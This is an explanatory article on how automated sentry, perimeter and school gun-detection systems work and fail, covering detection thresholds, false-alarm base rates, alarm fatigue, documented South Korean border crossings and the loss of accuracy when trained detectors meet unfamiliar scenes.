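# How automated sentry and detection systems fail in the field: unfamiliar scenes, disguises and adversarial objects

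## What an automated sentry does between the scene and the alarm

An automated sentry uses sensors and software to watch a place and raise an alarm when it detects a person, a vehicle or a weapon. Armies use these systems on borders, companies use them along fences, and some schools use them to monitor video from their corridors. Most are unarmed. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found only three models of gun turret that detect and track people automatically, two from South Korea and one from Israel.

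Armed and unarmed systems share the same basic chain of parts. A sensor records the scene, and a motion trigger, if there is one, picks out the moments when something changes. A detector, a trained model, draws boxes around objects in the image and gives each box a class ("person", "vehicle", "gun") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system raises an alarm when the score is above a set threshold. In many systems, a tracker first links the boxes from frame to frame into one moving object, and the alarm waits until that object has lasted for a while. Then a person looks at the picture, and somebody responds. The order varies between products, and some run the detector on every frame. But each part can only work on what the earlier parts pass along, so a detector that depends on a motion trigger will miss anything that doesn't set off the trigger.

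The chain can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a real target that causes no alarm, and a false alarm is any alarm that goes off with no target present. The NRC, the US regulator of nuclear plants, uses "false alarm" only for faults in the equipment itself and calls an alarm set off by wind, wildlife or traffic a "nuisance alarm". The wider meaning is more useful because a guard has to get up and look in either case.

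The NRC is also strict about the human part, holding that "detection without assessment is not considered detection". This is sensible because every sensor also reacts to things other than intruders. But a guard can only dismiss false alarms, not correct misses, because a miss never reaches the guard's screen.

### A gun, a fence and a corridor

The best-known armed sentry is the SGR-A1, a stationary gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the South Korean government, which unveiled it in September 2006 as a way to relieve soldiers on the border with the North. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) lists its sensors as three low-light cameras plus heat and motion detectors, used with pattern-recognition software. According to *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007), the software is designed to distinguish humans from animals and other objects. Samsung Techwin's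 brochure, *SGR series*, describes the SGR-1, which appears to be the same gun or a close relative. One module keeps searching the area with a low-light camera and a thermal camera. A separate module, with its own camera, an illuminator and a laser rangefinder, tracks a target that the system has already found.

Accounts conflict on what the SGR-A1 does after it detects a person. SIPRI's researchers report that the gun can only alert an operator, who then takes control, speaks to the person through the gun's audio equipment and decides whether to fire. Velez-Green cites reports that the gun can select and engage targets itself while a human can only stop it, but he notes that Samsung Techwin denies this and concedes that no outsider can be sure. Sources also disagree about where the gun has been used. Army Technology, a trade news site relaying the Yonhap news agency, described a 2010 trial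 at a guard post in the Demilitarized Zone, the buffer strip between the two Koreas. SIPRI's researchers write that the armistice forbids such weapons in the zone, that none were ever placed there, and that the SGR-A1 has since been retired.

The performance figures need the most care because the press reported two versions of the commerce ministry's numbers on the day of the unveiling. Redmondmag's *S. Korea Unveils Armed Robot Guards* (2006) reports that the gun can distinguish people from vehicles at up to 2 km by day and 1 km at night. UPI (2006), a news agency, reports that it can observe up to 2.4 miles (about 3.9 km) by day and 1.2 miles (about 1.9 km) at night. Both could be true, because detecting an object takes much less detail than identifying it. Velez-Green's figures, two miles by day and one mile at night, fall in between.

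None of these numbers comes with an account of a test. A detection probability is the share of real targets that cause an alarm under stated conditions, but nobody stated whether the person walked or crawled, what the weather was, how many people out of a hundred the gun detected, or how many false alarms it raised. Samsung Techwin's brochure promises "no blind-spots" and gives no data. For a later South Korean border robot, Janes (2021) at least gave a target size, 0.3 m square, along with ranges of more than 1 km by day and more than 200 m at night. These are claims by manufacturers and ministries. The one report of a trial that went badly, in StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), comes from a commentary site and concerns the border sensors in general.

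Velez-Green points out that Samsung's engineers could treat any human in the border zone as an enemy, because civilians do not go there. This makes the software's task much easier, since the detector only has to decide whether something is a person. It could not make the finer distinction anyway, because sentry guns of this type rely mainly on heat and motion and, as SIPRI's researchers note, cannot tell a civilian from a soldier.

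Perimeter cameras rely on the same simplification. The network camera maker Axis designed its Perimeter Defender software for what the industry calls a sterile zone, an area where people are not supposed to be, such as the strip along a boundary fence. The software runs on the camera and detects moving people and vehicles, but does not distinguish between types of vehicle. It sends its alarms to the video system that the guards use. Sterile zones are standard enough that the British Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, a video benchmark for such products, includes a scenario for them.

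Software that looks for guns in school video follows the same steps as a system guarding a fence, but its detection task is much harder because a school corridor has no sterile zone. People are there all day, so detecting a person is no reason to raise an alarm. The software has to find a small object that a hand or a jacket may half cover. Typically a person reviews the image before anyone calls the police.

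How much authority a sentry system should have to fire is a separate question from how well it detects, but buyers have connected the two. The South Korean company DODAAM originally built its sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, to carry out every step alone, including firing. Prospective customers reportedly worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to SIPRI's researchers, the company says all current users now run it in a mode in which a human must enter a password and give the command to shoot.

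### From pixels to a box with a score

The motion trigger is the simplest link. In video, the software keeps a running picture of the empty scene, subtracts it from each new frame and reacts when enough pixels have changed significantly. Other sensors detect change in the same way without a picture. The NRC describes a microwave sensor in which a transmitter sends a signal along a strip of ground to a receiver at the other end. Anything that moves into the strip disturbs the signal, and a disturbance above a preset level sets off the alarm. Circuitry compensates for very slow changes in the surroundings. Such a trigger often comes first because it uses little power or computing, but it gives no information about what moved.

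The detector draws boxes around objects in each frame and assigns each object a class. A colour frame of 640 by 640 pixels contains 1,228,800 numbers, three for each pixel. A thermal frame has one number per pixel, for the infrared radiation arriving from that direction. Each layer of the model multiplies small patches of numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Early layers respond to edges and contrasts. Later layers respond to combinations of these that tended to go with heads, legs or wheels in the training images. The model learns these combinations during training. Engineers collect images on which people have drawn boxes by hand, measure how far the model's boxes and classes are from the hand-drawn ones, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to shrink the gap.

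In many designs the last layer produces the same number of candidate boxes for every image, even an empty one. Several recent versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, produce 8,400 candidates for a frame of the size above. Each candidate has four numbers for its position and size, and a raw score *z* for each class, which the model converts to a value between 0 and 1 using the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95, and −3 becomes 0.05. In an ordinary scene, nearly all candidates have converted scores close to 0. Several candidates usually cover the same person, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the ones that overlap it heavily.

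The confidence score measures how strongly part of an image matches the patterns the model learned in training. The model has no separate output for "unlike anything in the training data", so it scores an unfamiliar object the same way it scores any other.

The farther away a person is, the fewer pixels the detector has to work with. Suppose a camera image 1,920 pixels wide covers a 100-metre stretch of ground. A standing person 1.7 m tall and half a metre across takes up about 33 by 10 pixels. At twice the distance through the same lens, the person takes up about 16 by 5, or a quarter as many pixels. The guard who checks the alarm has the same problem, so the NRC sets a pixel requirement for each type of assessment: detection (something is there), classification (it is a person) and identification.

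### Where to put the threshold

On a single evening, a detector might draw one box around a man walking along the fence at dusk, with a score of 0.62, and another around a flapping tarpaulin, with a score of 0.58. With the threshold at 0.6, the system correctly raises an alarm for the man only. At 0.5 it also raises one for the tarpaulin, and at 0.7 it misses the man. Over thousands of boxes, the scores of people overlap with those of everything else, so every threshold produces some errors. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

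If the man wears a bulky coat that lowers his score to 0.55, he scores below the tarpaulin, and no threshold separates the two correctly. Tuning therefore cannot fix every detection failure in the field, because moving the threshold changes which errors the operator gets but not how the detector ranks the boxes.

If the score were the true chance *p* that a box contains an intruder, there would be a neat rule for the setting. Raise the alarm when *p* times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, which works out as

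*p* > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss).

If missing an intruder is 999 times as bad as a wasted look at the screen, the threshold should be 0.001. In practice, it is hard to quantify how bad either error is, and the score may not be calibrated, meaning it may not equal the chance of being right. There is no particular reason to expect a vendor's default threshold, such as 0.5, to be correct.

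### Rare intruders and frequent frames

The number of false alarms a site can tolerate depends on how rarely real intruders come. The following numbers are invented and favorable to the system.

Software that analyses 10 frames a second from one camera processes 864,000 frames a day. If it raises one false alarm per million frames, it will raise about 0.86 false alarms a day. A site with 100 such cameras will have about 86 a day, or one every 17 minutes.

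If one intruder comes every 100 days across the whole site, and the detection probability is 0.95, real alarms arrive at a rate of 0.95/100 = 0.0095 a day. With 86.4 false alarms a day, about one alarm in 9,000 is real. If three guards split the day between them, each would meet a real alarm roughly once in 316 shifts. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms only to about one in 8,600. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about one false alarm in nine billion frames.

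The system may still be worth having. If each look at the screen takes ten seconds, checking 86 alarms takes less than a quarter of an hour a day, which is much less work than watching 100 screens. But it is unclear whether a guard who has dismissed thousands of alarms in a row still looks properly at the next one.

The same arithmetic shows why a high confidence score can mislead. Suppose that half the boxes in a laboratory test contained people, and that nine out of ten boxes with a score around 0.9 were correct. A score around 0.9 then multiplies the odds that a box contains a person by nine. On a site with one real person for every 9,000 person-like bushes, shadows and dogs, that raises the odds from 1 to 9,000 to only 1 to 1,000, even if the detector works as well as it did in the laboratory.

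False frames in video tend to come in runs, because a shadow that resembles a crouching man will still resemble one a tenth of a second later. The calculation instead assumes that frames err independently, so that each false frame is a separate alarm. This assumption doesn't affect the average number of false frames, but it does affect the number of separate alarms. If each run lasts 30 seconds, it fills 300 frames, and the site's average of 86 false frames a day amounts to one run every three or four days.

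A tracker merges a burst of detections into a single alarm and discards boxes that appear for only one frame. Persistent errors still get through, such as a coat left on a fence post, so false alarms are more common than they would be if errors were independent from frame to frame. In that case, requiring two consecutive frames would cut the chance of a false alarm from one in a million to one in a trillion, or about one every 32 years for the whole site. Requiring more frames can also cause misses. A person who crosses a gap in half a second appears in five frames, so a tracker that requires ten will discard a correct detection.

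Misses are correlated too. When a detector misses someone in tall grass, the cause is usually still there in the next 200 frames. If misses were independent, a detector that caught a walking person in only half of all frames would get 200 chances in 20 seconds and would practically never miss the person entirely. Because they aren't independent, per-frame accuracy gives little idea of how many intruders a system will catch.

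### Inputs nobody chose and inputs an opponent chose

Some failures happen without anyone trying to cause them. Fog comes down, the owner moves the camera to a site with different vegetation, or a person crawls where the people in the training images walked. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift, and a single input unlike anything in the training data is called an out-of-distribution input. People cause other failures deliberately, using a disguise, a decoy (an object built to pass for a real target), or an adversarial pattern, which an attacker computes to make the model err and then prints, wears or heats.

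An average detection rate applies to intruders who arrive at random, but not to those who choose when to arrive. Suppose a site misses 5% of intruders, and that every miss happens in thick fog, which covers 5% of nights. Against people who turn up on random nights, the detection probability is 0.95, and a long enough trial would confirm it. Against someone who has noticed the pattern and waits for fog, it is zero.

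As the example suggests, the line between the two is not sharp, since an opponent can pick a condition that occurs naturally. A system's average performance over conditions nobody chose therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum performance against an opponent who chooses them. How far performance falls depends on how much the opponent can find out about the system.

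## Motion triggers and the guards who answer them

A motion trigger reacts to changes in the heat reaching a sensor, the strain on a fence or the brightness of pixels, and a guard then has to find out what caused the change. The South Korean army has guarded most of its border with the North with such triggers since 2015–16. It has had to explain publicly how several people got past both the sensors and the soldiers watching the screens, so the system's failures are unusually well documented.

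### Heat and fences

A passive infrared sensor, the kind in most burglar alarms and porch lights, emits no signal. Its sensing element is a crystal that produces a voltage when the infrared radiation falling on it changes. The sensor typically has two of these elements, wired so that their voltages oppose each other, behind a lens that divides the view into zones. If the whole scene warms up, both elements respond together and their voltages cancel. A warm body walking from one zone into the next affects one element before the other, and the circuit registers a pulse.

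The size of the pulse depends on the temperature contrast between the body and the ground behind it. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so clothing at 28°C radiates about 102 watts per square metre more than ground at 10°C, but only about 6 watts more than ground at 27°C. A sensor sensitive enough to detect a person on a warm evening will therefore react to much smaller disturbances on a cold one. A deer crossing the zones produces a pulse similar to a person's, as does a sun-warmed branch swinging in front of cool ground.

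Fence sensors respond to movement of the fence. On the South Korean border, an optical fibre runs along the wire, and cutting or disturbing it changes the light that comes out at the end. Yang, a military correspondent for the Asia Business Daily, reports in *15.9km of Frontline Science-based Surveillance Network Not Restored* that contact by either people or animals sets off the sensors. Guards then need cameras to see what touched the wire.

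### When a standing man becomes background

The simplest way for video software to keep its picture of the empty scene up to date is a running average for each pixel:

mean(t) = (1 − a) × mean(t−1) + a × I(t)

Here I(t) is the pixel's brightness in the current frame, from 0 to 255, and *a* is a small number that sets how fast the average follows the scene. The software marks the pixel as changed when its brightness differs from the average by more than *k* standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much that pixel normally flickers. If it is 5 grey levels and *k* is 2.5, the limit is 12.5 levels.

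If the flicker follows a normal distribution, noise alone will push a pixel over that limit about 1.2% of the time, or about 3,800 pixels in each 640-by-480 frame. So the software ignores scattered pixels and reacts only to connected groups above a minimum size. The minimum size also filters out most insects and distant birds, but it causes the software to miss distant people.

Suppose a man in a dark coat steps in front of a pale wall and stands still. The coat differs from the wall by 50 levels. With *a* = 0.01, each frame closes 1% of the remaining gap, so after *n* frames the gap is 50 × 0.99^n. After 138 frames, 0.99^n is below a quarter and the gap is below 12.5. At 10 frames a second, the system treats the man as background after about 14 seconds.

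This can happen much faster in the many versions that also update the standard deviation from recent frames, because the man's arrival raises it as a burst of flicker would. If the software updates the variance at the same rate as the mean, the limit rises to meet the shrinking gap after 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds. A common remedy is to stop updating any pixel currently marked as changed, but then a car that parks in view stays marked until somebody resets the system.

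A smaller *a* makes the average adapt more slowly, so at 0.001 the man takes about 139 seconds to fade. But the average also lags further behind changes in the light. A mist that brightens the picture by 40 levels over three minutes would cause an alarm at this setting, though not with the faster average. Both settings would raise an alarm when the edge of a cloud darkens the ground by 50 levels in four seconds, because the change crosses the limit in little more than one second.

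Wind is worse because a single average can't describe a pixel that alternates between two values. If a pixel shows a leaf (brightness 60) half the time and sky (160) the other half, its average settles near 110, a value the pixel never has. With the limit fixed at 12.5, every sway of the branch counts as a change. If the software learns the pixel's standard deviation, which is 50, the limit becomes 125 and almost nothing that passes in front of the branch can trigger it. Chris Stauffer and Eric Grimson's *Adaptive Background Mixture Models for Real-Time Tracking* (1999) dealt with this by keeping several averages per pixel, such as one for the leaf and one for the sky.

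CDnet 2014, a public benchmark by Yi Wang, Pierre-Marc Jodoin and colleagues, compares such methods on 53 videos in 11 categories. Its usual score combines precision (the share of marked pixels that really changed) and recall (the share of changed pixels that the software marked) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where 1 is perfect. Stauffer and Grimson's method scores about 0.82 on the easy videos, 0.63 on moving backgrounds such as water and foliage, and 0.41 at night. SuBSENSE, a method from 2014, scores about 0.95, 0.82 and 0.56 on the same three groups. It scores only 0.35 on videos from cameras that pan and zoom, because the whole picture changes whenever the camera turns.

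Neural networks have since scored around 0.98 on CDnet, but they were trained on labelled frames from the same videos, so their scores are little help in predicting how they would perform at a new fence. The benchmark also scores pixels rather than alarms. Outlining a fox correctly counts as a success, so a system with a perfect score would still send the guard an alarm for every animal that crossed the strip.

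### An alarm every four and a half minutes

The South Korean system combines cameras that watch the approaches, sensors on the fence, and a control room that connects them. *Exploratory Study on the Success Factors of the GOP Scientific Guard System* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) traces it to an urgent army project of 2005, after a civilian crossed to the North and a northern soldier crossed to the South. (GOP stands for general outpost, the line of positions along the southern fence of the Demilitarized Zone.) The army judged both the pilot of 2006–07 and a first full version in 2012 unfit for combat use. According to Yang, in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*, the army then relaxed the performance requirements considerably because commanders regarded installation as an achievement. Only Yang gives that motive, but the failed tests are not in dispute.

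According to Yang, the Joint Chiefs of Staff analysed the system from February to June 2020 and found that each company outpost had a false alarm every 4 minutes and 30 seconds on average. Birds landing on the fence or a strong wind could set one off. At 320 false alarms a day, one soldier spending a minute on each would need over five hours a day. A single outpost would have about 117,000 a year, while the whole front has had roughly two real crossings a year since 2012, based on figures in *A Development Direction for Scientific Guard Systems* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2023). The base-rate problem is therefore even worse here than in the invented example of a site with 100 cameras.

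The figure should be treated with some caution. Yang writes that the Joint Chiefs ran the analysis to justify buying a successor system, which gave them a reason to find fault with the old one. The figure covers only the months from late winter to early summer, and Yang does not separate fence alarms from camera alarms. Still, a buyer's admission that its own equipment performs badly is more believable than a seller's praise, and even a tenth of that rate would mean 32 false alarms a day.

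The system also breaks down. Yang reports 2,749 malfunctions and errors from September 2015 to August 2020, or 1.5 a day. Kwon and colleagues, several of them instructors at the Army College, cite an army submission listing 811 breakdowns and 12,190 alarm malfunctions and errors between 2017 and June 2022. They compare this with an earlier submission of 5,225 failures over three years and conclude that the system has hardly improved. The counts don't reliably show a trend, because the army evidently changed what it was counting. Even 12,190 alarm errors in five and a half years is only about six a day for the entire front, which is inconsistent with 320 a day at one outpost unless the army left out most alarms caused by wind and animals.

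Foliage and weather also cause misses. Kwon and colleagues write that foliage hides people from spring to autumn and that detection drops sharply in fog and rain. Storm damage can take months to repair. Yang reports that 15.9 km of the sensor network was still out of action in November 2020 after the August rains.

People in the army disagree about whether the system has been worth having. Kim and colleagues describe a 2020 survey in which commanders and staff officers rated it effective, especially for saving manpower, but criticise the survey for never defining effectiveness. Kwon and colleagues say the system saved almost no manpower, because the soldiers who used to stand in guard posts now sit in front of monitors or wait to respond.

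### What repeated false alarms do to the person checking

Kwon and colleagues also claim that the false alarms have led some guards to turn down the sound and made others numb to it. They offer no measurements, but laboratory experiments make the claim plausible.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave students a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were genuine. This is a poor strategy, because someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones and answers a quarter of them at random catches only a quarter of the real events. It would be better to answer all of them or none, depending on how serious a miss would be.

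That result does not extrapolate linearly to a border outpost, where far fewer than one alarm in 10,000 is genuine. A soldier who answered alarms only as often as they were genuine would answer almost none, and soldiers clearly do answer some. Unlike the students, they face punishment for missing a genuine alarm, and they can often see at once on a screen that an alarm is false, set off by a heron for example.

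But people looking at a screen overlook things they rarely find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. The tools were no harder to see, but the volunteers gave up searching sooner. A guard checking alarm pictures is looking for a target thousands of times rarer still.

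False alarms may also do more damage than an equal number of misses. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), with students who flew a simulated task while an automatic aid monitored a set of gauges. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means continuing other work while it is silent. An aid prone to misses mainly reduced reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more.

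Frequent false alarms don't always lead people to ignore alerts. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision alerts at American air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, yet they found no sign that controllers had started ignoring alerts. Controllers watch the traffic anyway and often know about a conflict before the alert sounds, and an alarm that is right half the time is very good by border standards. Guards should be most likely to ignore alarms when almost all of them are false and they have no other source of information, as on a night shift at a fence.

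Civilian alarm systems impose the same burden, though less intensely. *Evaluation and Challenges of the 'Verified Report System' to reduce False Alarm* (Lee, 2015) found that 82.4% of alarm reports to South Korea's police emergency line were false before a screening rule took effect in July 2013.

### Four crossings

The Joint Chiefs investigated each of the best-known crossings and briefed the press or parliament, so the accounts agree on most points but are not independent of one another. For example, in *South Korean military report faults border guards for overlooking North Korean defector*, Ditzler and Chang (2021) had to rely on the Yonhap news agency after a spokesman declined to give them a transcript of the briefing.

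Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea* describes how a 24-year-old man who had defected from North Korea returned by river from Ganghwa Island in the early hours of 18 July 2020. A sentry about 200 metres away saw the lights of his taxi at 2:18 a.m. but neither checked nor reported them. The man squeezed through a drainage channel whose old barriers had partly broken and entered the water at 2:46. Ordinary military surveillance cameras filmed him five times and thermal devices twice as he crossed, but the soldiers took him for floating debris. The military learned of the crossing eight days later, from North Korean reports.

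The cameras recorded him. The failures were the neglected barrier and human judgement, but the Joint Chiefs conceded that he was hard to identify in the pictures. At night, a head in a river takes up few pixels, and the water around it keeps moving. The recording equipment had also malfunctioned, and investigators could not recover that night's thermal footage, so it is unclear how they established the two thermal sightings.

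In November 2020 the sensors on the fence in Goseong, on the east coast, failed to detect a man climbing over it, so the soldiers at the screens received no alarm. He was a former gymnast weighing about 50 kg. Yang's *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* reports that the Joint Chiefs traced the failure to a loose screw in a component at the top of the fence, and that nobody had inspected the system since its installation around 2015–16. Kim's *S. Korean military finds vulnerabilities in inter-Korean border surveillance system*, for the broadcaster Arirang, reports that officials also considered whether he had put too little strain on the sensors, or whether five years of wind and weather had worn them out. According to Asia Economy's *The Foundation of National Security Lies in Soldiers*, the soldiers had noticed a man north of the border the day before, but the climber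 was not caught until 14 hours after he crossed the fence.

The swimmer of 16 February 2021 is the case people usually cite for alarm fatigue. He came ashore near Goseong in a diving suit at about 1:05 a.m. Four coastal cameras recorded him five times by 1:38, and the system sounded two alarms. He went under the fence through a drain that was not on the military's list of such channels. Cameras along a second fence, owned by the navy, filmed him three times between 4:12 and 4:14, but no alarm sounded. Guards missed all eight of these sightings before noticing him at a checkpoint at 4:16, and troops captured him at 7:27. Yang's *Investigation of Swimming Defection* gives this breakdown of the ten sightings, and The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021) reports the lack of alarms at the second fence.

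WRVO (2021), an American public radio station citing Yonhap, reported that a soldier was adjusting the computerised surveillance system when one alarm went off, and he ignored it because he took it for an error. The other alarm went unanswered because a soldier was on a work-related phone call. Anyone changing the settings of a system that produces hundreds of false alarms a day has good reason to blame the next one on the settings, even if ignoring it looks bad in hindsight. The soldier's decision fits the experiments, but it doesn't prove that months of false alarms caused him to ignore this one, since he might have made the same guess on his first day.

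The Joint Chiefs blamed soldiers for not following procedure, but their own figures suggest the alarm system was also at fault. Five coastal sightings produced two alarms and three at the navy's fence produced none, so about six of the eight missed sightings came without an alarm. In those cases a soldier would have had to notice one small figure unprompted, among many screens in the middle of the night. The division also guards more than most, with 30 km of land border and 70 km of shore, according to Daum's *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer*. Choi recalled in *Defector's entry exposes diminishing military readiness at border* that a senior officer had already admitted, after the November crossing, that troops could not inspect every suspicious sign.

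On 1 January 2022, a man crossed the fence at 6:36 p.m. and set off the alarm. The military believes he was the gymnast who had crossed south in November 2020 and was now returning north. Six soldiers went to the spot, found no damage and reported nothing unusual. Three cameras had recorded him five times, but the pictures were blurry and a guard post partly hid the place where he climbed, according to Daum's *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times*.

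The unit then replayed the video, as it should have, but watched the wrong minutes. Yang reports in *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea* that the clock on the recording server was about four minutes off because nobody had synchronised it twice a day as the rules required. The head of the battalion's control room closed the matter without telling his commander. At 9:17 p.m. a thermal device detected the man inside the Demilitarized Zone, and officers assumed he was a North Korean coming south. The Associated Press (2022) reports that by the time they had changed their minds and sent troops, it was too late to stop him.

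Here the sensor detected a real person, but staff judged the alarm false. They had checked twice, and both times the evidence they received was wrong or incomplete. A correct assessment can also fail to reach the people who act on it, as happened with the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School near Baltimore.

In March 2020, two civilians cut the fence at the Jeju naval base and walked in. No alarm sounded because the camera system's motion detection was disabled, and the standby squad arrived two hours later, according to Choi in *Jeju Naval Base Fence Cut Alarm Malfunction*.

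These cases can't be used to estimate a detection probability, because the number of attempted crossings is unknown. Daniel Pinkston, a professor of international relations in Seoul, told DW that the military detects and deals with many other crossings, which rarely make the news. There may also have been undetected crossings that nobody announced, since the military found out about the July 2020 crossing only because North Korea announced it.

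### The AI upgrade and the plan for 2040

After the swimmer, the defence ministry decided to improve the surveillance system of the 22nd Division, which guards the Goseong area. The project began in 2022. The procurement agency, DAPA, tested thermal cameras with AI image analysis in 2023, bought them from S-1, a Samsung affiliate, and finished installing them in December 2024. A ceremony at the division on 3 January 2025 marked the handover. According to Yang, S-1 was also one of the contractors whose early systems failed the army's tests, though those tests took place long before and involved different equipment.

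Kwon and colleagues complain that the old system could not tell people from animals. In principle, image analysis can address this, because a trained detector placed behind the motion trigger can discard a heron before a soldier is alerted. DAPA says that the new cameras work well by day, by night and in bad weather, and that they have helped to reduce the weaknesses caused by false alarms, according to Majumdar's *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems*, written for the defence publisher Janes. DefenseMirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025) makes much the same claims. Neither article gives the number of false alarms before or after the change, and DAPA had earlier declined a request from Janes for more information about the cameras.

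No independent false-alarm figure for the upgraded system appears to be public. The policy paper *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) also relies on DAPA for its statement that front-line units use AI to analyse footage. Choi is concerned that imperfect AI could add to uncertainty in a crisis and lead to unintended escalation. In 2021, when the military was promoting an earlier plan for AI surveillance in the same division, a military official told Yang that no local officer understood what the equipment was or how it worked.

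The defence ministry nevertheless announced in 2026 that it would cut the number of troops at guard posts near the Demilitarized Zone from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI surveillance, Stars and Stripes (2026) reports. The reason is mostly demographic. The active force shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, and the number of eligible male conscripts could fall to 100,000 a year by 2045. The defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, called it physically impossible to keep lining the fence with soldiers.

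A smaller force makes the false-alarm rate matter more. With 6,000 soldiers instead of 22,000, the same number of alarms would mean 3.7 times as many for each soldier. False alarms would have to fall by 73% just to keep the load per soldier at its present level, which Kwon and colleagues consider intolerable. They favour a troop cut of about the same size, with one or two people running a control room, but only if false alarms and malfunctions fall to zero. No outdoor sensor is likely to achieve that. DAPA could show how close it has come by repeating the Joint Chiefs' 2020 count at the 22nd Division's outposts, over the same months and with the same definition of a false alarm.

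## Trained detectors in scenes unlike their training data

A detector that checks what set off a motion trigger can discard a heron only if it has learned to tell herons from people in the kind of scene where the heron lands. Engineers can train it on only a sample of scenes, and the model uses whatever features separated the classes in that sample. If almost every training image of a person shows someone standing on gravel in daylight, gravel predicts "person" about as well as legs do, and nothing in the training procedure favours using the legs.

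*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses photographs of cows to illustrate how recognition can fail in an unfamiliar scene. A commercial image-tagging service correctly labelled cows on an alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence. For a photograph of cows on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. A few photographs are weak evidence, but the mechanism behind the failure is easy to reproduce on paper.

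### How the background becomes part of the target

A model might be trained to tell frames containing a vehicle from frames without one, using equal numbers of each. Judging by the shape in the frame gives the right answer 90% of the time, while judging by the ground gives it 95% of the time, because 95% of the vehicle frames came from sandy sites and 95% of the empty ones from scrubland.

If the two cues err independently within each class, the best raw score adds or subtracts the log odds of each cue, which are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for shape and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for ground. When the cues disagree, the score follows the ground because its weight is larger. This model is right on 95% of frames, compared with 90% for a model that uses shape alone, so training favours relying on the ground.

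Now the owner installs the detector at a site that is all scrub. A vehicle with a perfectly clear shape gets a raw score of 2.2 − 2.9, or about −0.7, which converts to a confidence of 0.32. With the threshold at 0.5, the system never raises an alarm. On bare sand, it would raise one in every frame. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 at the scrub site would recover 90% of the vehicles and cause false alarms in 10% of empty frames, the same performance as the shape cue alone. To make that change, the operator would have to know that the ground no longer helped distinguish vehicles from empty frames, and the 95% test result doesn't show this. Real networks combine thousands of unnamed cues, which makes the problem harder to spot.

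Stated formally, let P be the distribution of scenes and correct labels behind the training data, and Q the distribution at the site. Let L(f(x), y) be 1 when model *f* gets scene *x* wrong and 0 when it gets it right. The expected errors are

R_P(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)] and R_Q(f) = E_Q[L(f(x), y)].

Training lowers a detector's average loss on a sample of images, and a test on held-out images from the same source estimates its error on that source. Neither step uses the scenes the detector will face in the field. If a model always fails in fog and never elsewhere, its error rate equals the share of foggy scenes. If fog makes up 1% of the training images and 40% of the nights at a riverside fence, the error rises from 1% to 40% without any change in the model. If the training images contain no fog, the model can have zero test error and still fail completely on a foggy night.

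A model's error rates under P and Q cannot differ by more than the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of scenes. This limit is useful when the two distributions nearly coincide. But a fixed camera shows the same background all year, and if that background never appeared in training, the gap is close to 1 and the limit guarantees nothing. In theory, then, a model at a new site could do anything from losing no accuracy to failing completely, so the actual loss has to be measured by experiment.

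### The same animals at a new camera

The best controlled experiments come from biologists' camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Apart from their targets, they closely resemble perimeter systems, and wind and warm air rising off the ground cause false triggers in both.

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier, which labels a whole image without drawing boxes, on images from ten of the cameras. They tested it on images the same ten cameras took on other days, and on images from nine cameras not used in training. All the cameras were in one region with the same species, so the two test sets differed mainly in the camera and the scene.

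The classifier got 19% of images wrong at the familiar cameras and 41% wrong at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups and probably doesn't explain the gap. Cropping each image to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. Cropping removes most of the background, yet the error rate still more than doubled at new cameras, so the background can't be the only cause. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differed.

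Detectors did better. Beery and colleagues scored one on average precision, which combines misses and false boxes and is 100% for a perfect detector. The detector scored about 77% at familiar cameras and 71% at new ones. Cameras took up to five frames per trigger, and keeping only the most confident box from each burst raised the score to about 85% in both places. This is encouraging for sentry systems, which usually have video and only have to find a person, a simpler task than telling a bobcat from a cat.

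Despite this average, only 1% of the boxes were correct at the setting that found 95% of the animals. A site that treats a miss as far worse than a false alarm has to run its detector near that setting, where it would get 99 false boxes for every correct one.

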